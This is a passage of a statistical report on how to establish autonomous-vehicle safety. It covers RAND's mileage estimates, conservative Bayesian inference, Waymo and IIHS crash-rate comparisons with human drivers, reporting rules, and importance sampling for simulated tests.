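| No failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Shown to be better, if truly 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the clean-run formula, 3/p. The second is the 96 events from above divided by the rate: 96 / 0.0000000109 = 8.8 billion. The third uses the formula

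miles = a × (2.487 / (h − a))²

where h is the human rate and a is the vehicle's. The 2.487 is the sum of two terms. One, 1.645, limits the chance of declaring a vehicle better when it is not to 5%. The other, 0.842, gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that is real. Without the second term, the answer falls from 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but the test then misses a real improvement half the time. The difference between the rates is squared, so small improvements are very expensive to prove. A 5% improvement in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

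By the same standard, a tester who knows neither vehicle's rate would need about 4.6 million runs each of A and B to have an 80% chance of showing that A's rate is lower.

Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by imagining 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, or 21.9 million miles a year. This fleet would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion. They assumed that the failure rate is constant and the human rate is known exactly, and they used national figures for all roads and all motor vehicles. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries, and recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies.

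### Mileage by late 2026

The largest driverless fleet, Waymo's, has now driven more miles than the lowest of RAND's figures for deaths. It passed 300 million autonomous miles in October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). It adds 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*), about nine times the pace of RAND's imagined fleet. At a constant pace, Waymo would still need about 43 years to reach 8.8 billion miles. If its annual mileage doubled every year, it would reach that total in the fifth year.

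Tesla's robotaxis are far behind, with 10 million miles by December 2026. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total includes supervised driving. The billions of miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its supervised system are not driverless.

Driving 275 million miles is enough to show a fatality rate below the national 1.09 per 100 million miles only if there are no deaths. Each death increases the miles needed, to about 435 million with one death, 578 million with two and 1.6 billion with ten, by the exact Poisson calculation. Waymo includes fatal crashes in a broader category of serious injuries or worse and does not report them separately, because it judges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also a poor comparison for a service that drives mainly on city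 streets, a problem discussed in the next section.

Waymo's mileage exceeds every figure in RAND's table for injuries and crashes, so a developer can measure these rates on the road. But Waymo accumulated most of those miles while running a commercial service, so its mileage does not refute RAND's warning, which was about proving safety before release.

### Whether RAND overstated the mileage

Some critics think RAND's figures are far too high. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of an exchange on a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven at 25 miles per hour for one hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

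Jones's arithmetic is right, and Waymo's pace shows that the fleet RAND assumed was too small to be a guide to the future. But his objection is only to the number of years. He accepted the calculation of 8.8 billion miles, although he had other doubts about Poisson models for software failures. A large fleet also exposes many more people to a vehicle whose safety nobody has yet established, so it does not solve the problem of testing before release.

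Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, had used a normal distribution to estimate that billions of miles were needed. That distribution is inaccurate when crashes are few. Young used an exact Poisson method for zero to ten fatal crashes and found that fleets in California, the United States and China would need only millions of miles. A fleet in Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes, would need 1.9 billion.

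The choice of distribution cannot explain most of this gap. RAND did not use the normal distribution to calculate the 275 million miles. It did for the 8.8 billion miles, but that distance corresponds to 96 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to be good. The normal interval is 77 to 115 deaths, and the exact interval is 78 to 117.

Young's criticism does apply when the vehicle is much safer than human drivers, but in that case the formula gives too few miles rather than too many. For a vehicle with 80% fewer deaths, RAND's third formula gives 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a vehicle with no deaths needs 275 million by the exact calculation. For the same 80% chance of success, the exact calculation gives about 578 million miles, and the vehicle passes if it has two deaths or fewer.

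So the assumed improvement matters much more than the distribution. Assuming 80% fewer deaths instead of 20% cuts the requirement from 11 billion miles to about 0.6 billion, which Waymo would reach in about a year and a half at its present pace. RAND's figures, in the billions of miles, are correct for a vehicle slightly better than human drivers but much too high for one that is far better. Even a vehicle with a perfect record would need 275 million miles at RAND's benchmark, or 211 million with the slightly more lenient method that Young used.

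Another criticism is that looking at deaths alone wastes evidence. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in RAND's figures, and a vehicle that rarely injures anyone probably rarely kills anyone either. If a vehicle causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, its injuries would have to be five times as likely to be fatal for its death rate to match theirs. That seems unlikely, but the injury count cannot rule it out. A vehicle could be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions and still fail to see a pedestrian on a fast road at night, much as B handles hard braking well and cut-ins badly.

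Kalra and Paddock thought their figures were too low, partly because the human rate is also uncertain. Waymo's worked example suggests that chance variation in the human data matters little. Waymo kept its own 34 crashes fixed and varied the human mileage. Above 100 million human miles, the interval for the comparison hardly changed. Unreported human crashes are a more serious problem because more miles do not correct for them.

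### Miles that are neither independent nor alike

All of these calculations assume that each mile has the same, independent chance of a crash. Real miles differ widely in risk, but the calculations still work if crashes are independent and the mix of easy and hard miles stays the same. The number of crashes then very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, and the interval correctly describes the average rate for that mix. If the mix changes, that average no longer applies, and the tester must reweight the results as described in the previous section.

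Dependence between crashes is a bigger problem. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so an unusual road layout that causes one car to crash may cause others to crash too. If collisions always came in pairs with a common cause, 96 collisions would represent only 48 separate events, and the rate would be known to within 28% instead of 20%. The same problem arises in simulation if a tester repeats scenarios. Running 1,000 scenarios 201 times each gives 201,000 runs, but if the software always reacts the same way to a given scenario, they contain no more information than one run of each.

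In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) use the same model, which treats each mile as independent of the others. They accept that it may fail when the road conditions or the vehicle change, but argue that it is often an acceptable approximation.

### Software updates

Developers change the software while they collect miles, so much of the record comes from versions no longer in use. Suppose a developer releases four versions in turn, and each completes 50,000 runs without a collision. The 200,000 runs together show, at 95% confidence, that the four versions' average rate is below 1.5 collisions per 100,000 runs, but the latest version's 50,000 runs show only that its rate is below 6 per 100,000.

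The older runs don't improve that second figure unless the tester makes an assumption about the updates, such as that none of them made the vehicle worse. Without one, the first three versions might never have collided and the fourth could have a rate of 6, which would still give an average of 1.5. If no update made the vehicle worse, the latest version is at least as good as the average, so the limit of 1.5 applies to it too. In this example, the assumption lowers the limit as much as 150,000 more runs of the latest version would. It is hard to check, because an update that fixes one fault can introduce another.

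Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because recent miles make up most of the total and splitting the record would weaken the statistics. It also points out that studies of older safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, often group several manufacturers together. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the whole service has affected safety. Waymo relies on separate checks before release to judge a new version.

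A bigger fleet helps because it drives more miles on each software version. If Waymo updated its software once a quarter, its fleet would drive about 50 million miles on each version. At Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that would produce about 34 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. Even a quarter with no deaths, however, would show only that the death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the national rate.

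Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict the effect of updates from past trends. They used software reliability growth models, which estimate how quickly failures become rarer as developers fix faults. Their data covered 51 months of Waymo testing and 528 disengagements, cases where a human driver took over from the car. Several of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Once corrected for past errors, the more accurate models predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

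That is useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using such models to show that serious failures are very rare. The latest update might reverse the trend, and the model would not reflect the change until the next failure. A disengagement would occur within thousands of miles, but a death could take hundreds of millions.

### Using evidence from before the road test

RAND's clean-record calculation leaves out anything a developer learned before the first mile. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, defended the calculation in the exchange with Jones. He agreed that its assumption of an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but thought it useful to check whether a safety claim would hold even under that assumption. He thought it more realistic to ask how much driving adds to a developer's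 existing confidence, since nobody would build a vehicle without extensive precautions.

Strigini is a co-author of Zhao and colleagues' paper, which does this with conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The difficulty is that nobody can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare the conclusion depends heavily on its details. The conservative version asks for much less and assumes the worst about the rest. For deaths per mile, with a record free of deaths, it works as follows:

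1. The assessor sets an engineering goal, ε, and states a probability θ that the vehicle already meets it. In the paper's example, ε is one hundredth of the human rate and θ is 90%.
2. The assessor chooses the claim to be shown, that the rate is no higher than p. Here p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
3. Many different priors fit the assessor's one statement. The method picks the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. It puts the whole 90% at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the other 10% just above p, where a vehicle that fails the claim is most likely to get through the test.
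4. After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives the confidence in the claim:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The assessor then finds the n that brings this confidence to 95%. In the example, the odds that the vehicle meets the claim are 9 to 1 before the test and must reach 19 to 1, so a clean record must raise them by a factor of 2.11. This takes ln(2.11) / (p − ε), or 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the prior confidence is only 10%, the odds must rise from 1 to 9 to 19 to 1, which takes 476 million miles. The method gives RAND's figure when the prior confidence is about one half.

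Most of the reduction in miles comes from the prior, and the road test adds little evidence. A vehicle with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for RAND's 275 million. If the prior's 90% is wrong, the shorter test will often fail to show it.

The prior therefore needs strong support from evidence other than the road miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and, above all, safety subsystems that do not rely on machine learning, such as a simple monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a monitor by conventional methods. The evidence has to justify 90% confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is a demanding standard for a simulator or a backup system to meet. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to support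 priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from autonomous vehicles. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal ε, however long the clean record, because the assessor has stated nothing about lower rates.

The method requires far more miles when deaths occur during the test. In the paper's example, supporting a claim of 8.72 deaths per billion miles after 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. When deaths occur, the worst-case prior puts its 90% probability at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which the paper sets at one death in 10^15 miles. A vehicle that safe would almost never have a single death, so 43 deaths are very strong evidence against that rate. If the assessor raises the minimum to one death in 10^12 miles, the same formula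 gives about 45 billion miles, so an assumption that no road test could check changes the answer by 34 billion miles.

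## Comparing a fleet's crash rate with human drivers

A fleet's crash rate means little on its own, so researchers usually compare it with the rate for human drivers in the same places. Waymo notes that this takes only four counts: crashes and miles driven for both the fleet and the human drivers. But the choice of what to include in each count can change the result far more than chance does.

### Which crashes to count

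Researchers can count every contact, or only the crashes that were reported to the police, injured someone, set off an airbag or killed someone. This choice can change the count greatly. In a paper for Waymo, Victor, Kusano and colleagues found 20 contacts in the company's first million driverless miles, which were driven in parts of California and Arizona. Nine of the contacts caused no damage, and only two were comparable to the crashes in the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a national database of crashes that were reported to the police and left at least one vehicle needing a tow.

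| What counts as a crash | Crashes in Waymo's first million driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Any contact | 20 |
| Contact with damage | 11 |
| Police report and a tow | 2 |
| Reported injury | 0 |

The 20 contacts can't be compared with a human rate, because human drivers rarely report a touch that leaves no mark. Serious crashes are easier to compare, since most are recorded for both the fleet and human drivers, but they are rarer, so their rate is harder to estimate. Two crashes in a million miles give a 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles, by the Poisson method from the previous section. No injuries over the same distance is compatible with any injury rate up to 3.7 per million miles.

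Airbag deployments are a useful middle level. A sensor triggers the airbag, so the count does not depend on whether anyone complains of pain or calls the police.

### Which miles, and whose crashes

The crashes and miles used to calculate a crash rate must come from the same driving. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged 89 of Waymo's crashes serious enough for a police report. A human was supervising in 25 of them, and Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so those 25 must be excluded. The remaining 64 crashes over 50 million driverless miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Including all 89 would give 1.78, which is 39% higher.

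A second mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, when the country drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would look about a quarter better than human drivers on that comparison, but about a third worse if compared with 1.9. RAND's benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles is equivalent to the 1.9 figure, so the average human driver would fail it if measured the way a fleet is.

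Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside. In the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty in 31 of the company's 64 driverless crashes. Six of those 31 (19%) injured someone or had an unknown injury outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes (45%) with people aboard. If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries as often as the others, Waymo's injury rate would be about 39% higher, which would put it about 74% below the rate for human drivers instead of 81% below.

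Whether to make this correction depends on the question being asked. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it is not evidence of better driving. Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could cancel the benefit if they increase traffic.

### A benchmark for the same roads

Human crash rates differ so much from place to place that a national average is a poor benchmark for a city robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues calculated rates for the urbanized areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by dividing police-reported crashes by federal estimates of miles driven. They left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the study. Their figures for human drivers include trucks and buses, but passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of urban miles.

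Waymo uses a narrower comparison, based on counties instead of urbanized areas and limited to passenger vehicles. It also weights each district of a city by the miles its own cars drove there. This is the same reweighting used earlier for scenario types, applied to districts instead of encounters.

The boundary matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes mostly from geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most.

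Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The 47% figure understates the difference because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that the police may not know about. Waymo's benchmark uses a tighter geographic boundary, which better matches where the cars drive but requires more modelling, and Waymo, the company being evaluated, did that modelling.

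### Crashes that nobody reports

Robotaxi operators must legally report crashes, and their cars' sensors detect even light contact. Human drivers often settle privately or drive away. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

Vehicle A from the earlier example, with one encounter per mile, has 14.9 collisions per million miles, and its maker reports all of them. Suppose human drivers in the same traffic have 20 per million miles but report only half to the police. A's collision rate is then 49% higher than the police-recorded human rate of 10, but about 25% lower than the true human rate of 20.

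If 32% of injury crashes are missing from the human data, the recorded rate is 68% of the true one and can be corrected by dividing it by 0.68. Waymo makes this correction for its overall injury benchmark, but not for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Without the correction, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate, that reporting may differ between cities, and that it cannot easily put a confidence interval on the figure.

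The other remedy is to lower the fleet's figure. Teoh and colleagues read the operators' descriptions of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. This avoids guessing how many crashes human drivers do not report, but it relies on the judgement of three readers.

### The 2026 IIHS study

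Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They excluded 239 that happened off public roads, did not involve the automation or were not crashes, and two more with incomplete descriptions. They rated 80 of the remaining 736 as reportable to the police, 79 as possibly reportable and 577 as not reportable. They counted the 79 possibly reportable cases as reportable, which raises the robotaxis' crash rate.

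This left 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,500 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower.

The exact Poisson interval for a count of 64 is 49 to 82, or 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 203 crashes. Dividing 49 and 82 by 203 gives a ratio of 0.24 to 0.40, almost the same as the published interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

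The ratings affect the comparison more than chance does. The next table shows this by comparing Waymo with the same human rate of 4.06 under three ways of counting.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All reported to the government | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

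The bottom row is not a fair comparison, because it counts every robotaxi crash, however minor, but only the human crashes reported to police. It does show how wrong the ratings would have to be to overturn the result. Waymo's crash rate would match that of human drivers if 203 of its 372 crashes (55%) were reportable, but the researchers found that 17% were.

Some of the crash reports also mention police involvement, which provides a partial check on the count. Teoh and colleagues found that police involvement was mentioned in 68% of the crashes they rated reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their count is, if anything, too high. But the 16% applies to by far the largest group. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them, more than the 64 in the study. Using 83 would still leave Waymo's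 rate 59% below the human rate. The police may also well attend a minor robotaxi crash that they would ignore if it involved two private cars.

### Differences between cities

The study's result for all four cities hides large differences. The intervals in this table come from the exact Poisson method, with the human rates taken as known.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
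|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

The Austin figure is almost no evidence of how well Waymo drives there, because it is based on only two crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.93 crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 4% higher. With one crash fewer, it would have been 48% lower.

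San Francisco's figure is uncertain because the human crash rate for 2024 may be wrong. The federal estimate of human miles there rose 29% that year while recorded crashes fell 4%, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. Waymo drove 84% of its San Francisco miles in 2024. If each year's Waymo miles are compared with that year's human rate, Waymo's crash rate is 27% lower than the human rate instead of 35% lower, and the uncertainty interval includes no difference. With the 2023 human rate in place of the suspect 2024 one, Waymo's rate is 43% lower.

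Police practice may also affect the San Francisco result, as Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested. The IIHS figures offer some support. Injury crashes are 53% of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix, as would happen if San Francisco's police recorded fewer minor crashes. Arizona's lower damage threshold, $300 compared with $1,000 in California, could explain part of the gap. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 75% below the human rate.

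These problems hardly affect the combined result. Los Angeles had 41% of the human miles in the study but only 10% of Waymo's, so the mix of cities also differs. Matching Waymo's miles to the human rate for the same city and year gives a 69% reduction, almost the same as the published 68%.

Speed is harder to account for because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for 24% of the human ones. Slower streets might therefore explain part of Waymo's advantage. Darkness might put Waymo at a disadvantage, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes.

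The study is still a preprint and is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the crash descriptions and the mileage. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such comparisons.

### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo's own comparison runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, explains the method and covers the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes the data behind the results, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. The numbers of crashes in the table are calculated from the reductions that Waymo reports.

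| Crash level | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The airbag result shows the same reduction as the injury result. This is reassuring because the airbag result has no correction for under-reporting and does not depend on whether anyone was in the robotaxi.

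Among the large cities in the IIHS study, Waymo compares least favorably with human drivers in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury rate, at 90% below the human benchmark, and Los Angeles has the smallest, at 65%. In Austin, where Waymo has now driven 21 million miles, the rate is 84% below the benchmark. San Francisco's change in rank comes largely from the human benchmarks, so ranking cities by percentage reduction does not show how well the cars drive in each one.

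The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while its cars had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Waymo cannot easily prevent another driver from running into the back of its car, and in the IIHS study its car was the one struck in 13 of 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes.

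Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those in the human benchmark, although Waymo has fewer of them per mile. A comparison that uses only the mix of crash types would miss this lower rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that a crash type's share falls only if its rate falls by a larger percentage than the total crash rate.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reports an injury rate of 0.41 per million miles over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. The rate has risen since then, but the early figure is based on only three crashes and has an interval of 0.09 to 1.23, so the rise is not evidence that the cars have become worse.

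In a September 2026 post, Waymo claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Waymo calculated this by subtracting its own crashes from the number expected of human drivers and assuming at least one injured person per crash. The expected number includes a correction for under-reported human crashes. Without that correction, the difference would be about 510 crashes.

### Serious injuries and deaths

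Waymo's vehicles had three serious-injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 by Waymo's benchmark. Because three is a small count, its interval is wide, at 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Even if the benchmark were twice too high, Waymo's rate would be at least 70% lower than that of human drivers. The count could rise, because Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

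Fatal crashes are much rarer. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in that study. A fleet of average human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, so the absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles is very weak evidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

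At the same human rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately but includes them in its count of three serious crashes, so no more than three of the cases it has classified can be fatal. If one or none were fatal, that would be strong evidence of a lower death rate, because a fleet with the human rate would have so few less than 2% of the time. Two or three would not be strong evidence, because such a fleet would have two or fewer 6% of the time and three or fewer 15% of the time.

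The data are therefore enough to show whether Waymo has a higher or lower rate of injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where it drives. They are also enough for police-reportable crashes in the four IIHS cities combined, though not in each city. They are not yet enough for deaths. More robotaxi miles would not help with the lightest contacts, because there is no reliable count of these for human drivers.

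### American reporting rules

Most of these comparisons depend on one federal order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025. It requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For a driverless car, the company must report within five days if anyone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

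Companies must report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report damage only if their vehicle was the only one involved or struck something else. They no longer have to report a light bump into a stopped robotaxi. The autonomous vehicle was stationary in 58% of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study, so the number of reported contacts could fall sharply even if the driving doesn't change.

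The new rules may also affect injury counts. Waymo states that operators must report every crash with an alleged injury. But under the current order, a passenger's complaint of neck pain would not by itself make a crash reportable if the passenger did not go to hospital. If companies leave these cases out, their injury rates will fall slightly, but airbag counts will not be affected.

NHTSA said in its reply to public comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is an early warning of defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It declined to add mileage or near misses to the reporting requirements, citing the burden on companies, but said it can request mileage during an investigation. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the order but objected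 that the new version no longer covers some crashes and does little about under-reporting by companies.

### Choosing the human driver

Critics also question using the average human driver as the benchmark. Streetsblog USA, in a headline about the IIHS study, called human drivers a "way too low" safety bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a fleet safe, and that it is equally legitimate to ask how well a human could drive.

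The average human driver's crash rate is the right benchmark for estimating how crashes would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary driving. Nobody has a reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's published rate, they would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver.

Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crash rates in San Francisco. Human-driven Uber cars had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo had 14.1, a difference too small to be meaningful given that Waymo had only one million miles at the time. Cruise had 58.6 and 63.9 under its two permits, about four times the Uber rate. Uber drivers may report fewer minor contacts than a robotaxi company does, so the comparison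 probably favors them. But Waymo's and Cruise's rates differ too much for Waymo's results to represent the whole industry.

Quartz (2026) reported that analysts also had reservations because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a town that Waymo has not prepared for.

Insurers have reason to use liability claims because they can't learn from police reports how often they will have to pay. Claims data also reduce the reporting problem, because crashes involving human drivers and robotaxis enter the data in the same way, when someone files a claim.

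*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a claims study over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so Waymo's newer cars explain little of its advantage.

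These results support the crash data, but a liability claim concerns damage that the insured driver may have to pay for, while the IIHS and Waymo rates include crashes that others caused. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the claims research with Waymo, and claims records are much harder for outsiders to obtain than police reports.

### Harms that involve no crash

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can cause a death without colliding with anything. In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA said these were not rare edge cases.

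These events count toward a crash rate only if there is a collision. A fleet could cut its injury crashes by 82% and still delay ambulances more often than human drivers do. Measuring that would take counts of the obstructions and of the emergency scenes the cars encountered, and the federal order doesn't require either count.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car. For example, if a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the company may have to report the crash because its vehicle contributed, but the comparison excludes it. Police records count vehicles the same way, so neither side of the comparison includes crashes a driver causes without being hit.

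Lawmakers and regulators have begun to address these harms directly. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that, after NHTSA's warning, legislators introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines, coordination with emergency services and enforceable performance standards. NHTSA also plans tests of "behavioral competencies", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Transport Topics reports that the plan followed incidents that included construction zones and school buses. Such tests can check whether a car gives way to ambulances before it has delayed one.

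## Estimating rare collisions with fewer simulated runs

Estimating vehicle A's collision rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 6.7 million runs in ordinary traffic, of which only about 100 end in a collision. Importance sampling can reach the same precision with far fewer runs by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then correcting the result for the oversampling.

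### Weighting the collisions

The method has four steps:

1. The tester specifies P(x), the probability of each scenario in ordinary traffic.
2. The tester chooses a second distribution, q(x), in which dangerous scenarios are more common, and draws the test runs from it.
3. Each run that ends in a collision counts as P(x)/q(x) collisions instead of one. If the test draws a scenario 100 times too often, a collision in it has a weight of 0.01.
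4. The tester adds up the weights and divides by the total number of runs, including those without a collision.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. To see why, multiply and divide the integral for the collision rate by q(x):

P(D) = ∫ P(x) · 1{collision in x} dx = ∫ [P(x)/q(x)] · 1{collision in x} · q(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average weighted result when scenarios come from q, which is what the test measures. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) state in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that this works only if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that occurs in traffic and can end in a collision. If q(x) is zero for such a scenario, the test never draws it, and no weight can make up for its absence.

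An unbiased estimate can still vary widely from test to test. The variance of a single weighted run is

∫ [P(x)/q(x)] · 1{collision in x} · P(x) dx − P(D)²

In plain sampling every weight is one, so the variance is P(D) − P(D)². For a rare event P(D)² is negligible, and the ratio of the importance sampling variance to the plain sampling variance is almost exactly the average weight of the collisions that happen in ordinary traffic. If that average is 0.02, importance sampling needs a fiftieth as many runs for the same precision. If it is above one, importance sampling needs more runs than plain sampling.

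### Vehicle A with equal draws

Suppose a tester draws the three kinds of encounter equally often and makes 133,000 runs. The table gives the expected results for vehicle A.

| Encounter | Share in traffic | Share in test | Weight | Collisions | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary following | 0.99 | 1/3 | 2.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard braking ahead | 0.0099 | 1/3 | 0.0297 | 44 | 1.32 |
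| Close cut-in | 0.0001 | 1/3 | 0.0003 | 2,217 | 0.67 |
| All encounters | 1 | 1 | | 2,261 | 1.98 |

Dividing 1.98 by 133,000 gives 1.49 collisions per 100,000 encounters, which is A's true rate. With only three kinds of encounter, this is nearly the same as reweighting by scenario type, but weighting each run separately also works when no two runs are alike.

Hard braking causes about two thirds of A's collisions in traffic, and cut-ins cause the rest. The average weight of a collision is therefore 0.66 × 0.0297 + 0.34 × 0.0003, or 0.0198. This reduces the variance about 50-fold, so reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes 133,000 runs instead of 6.7 million.

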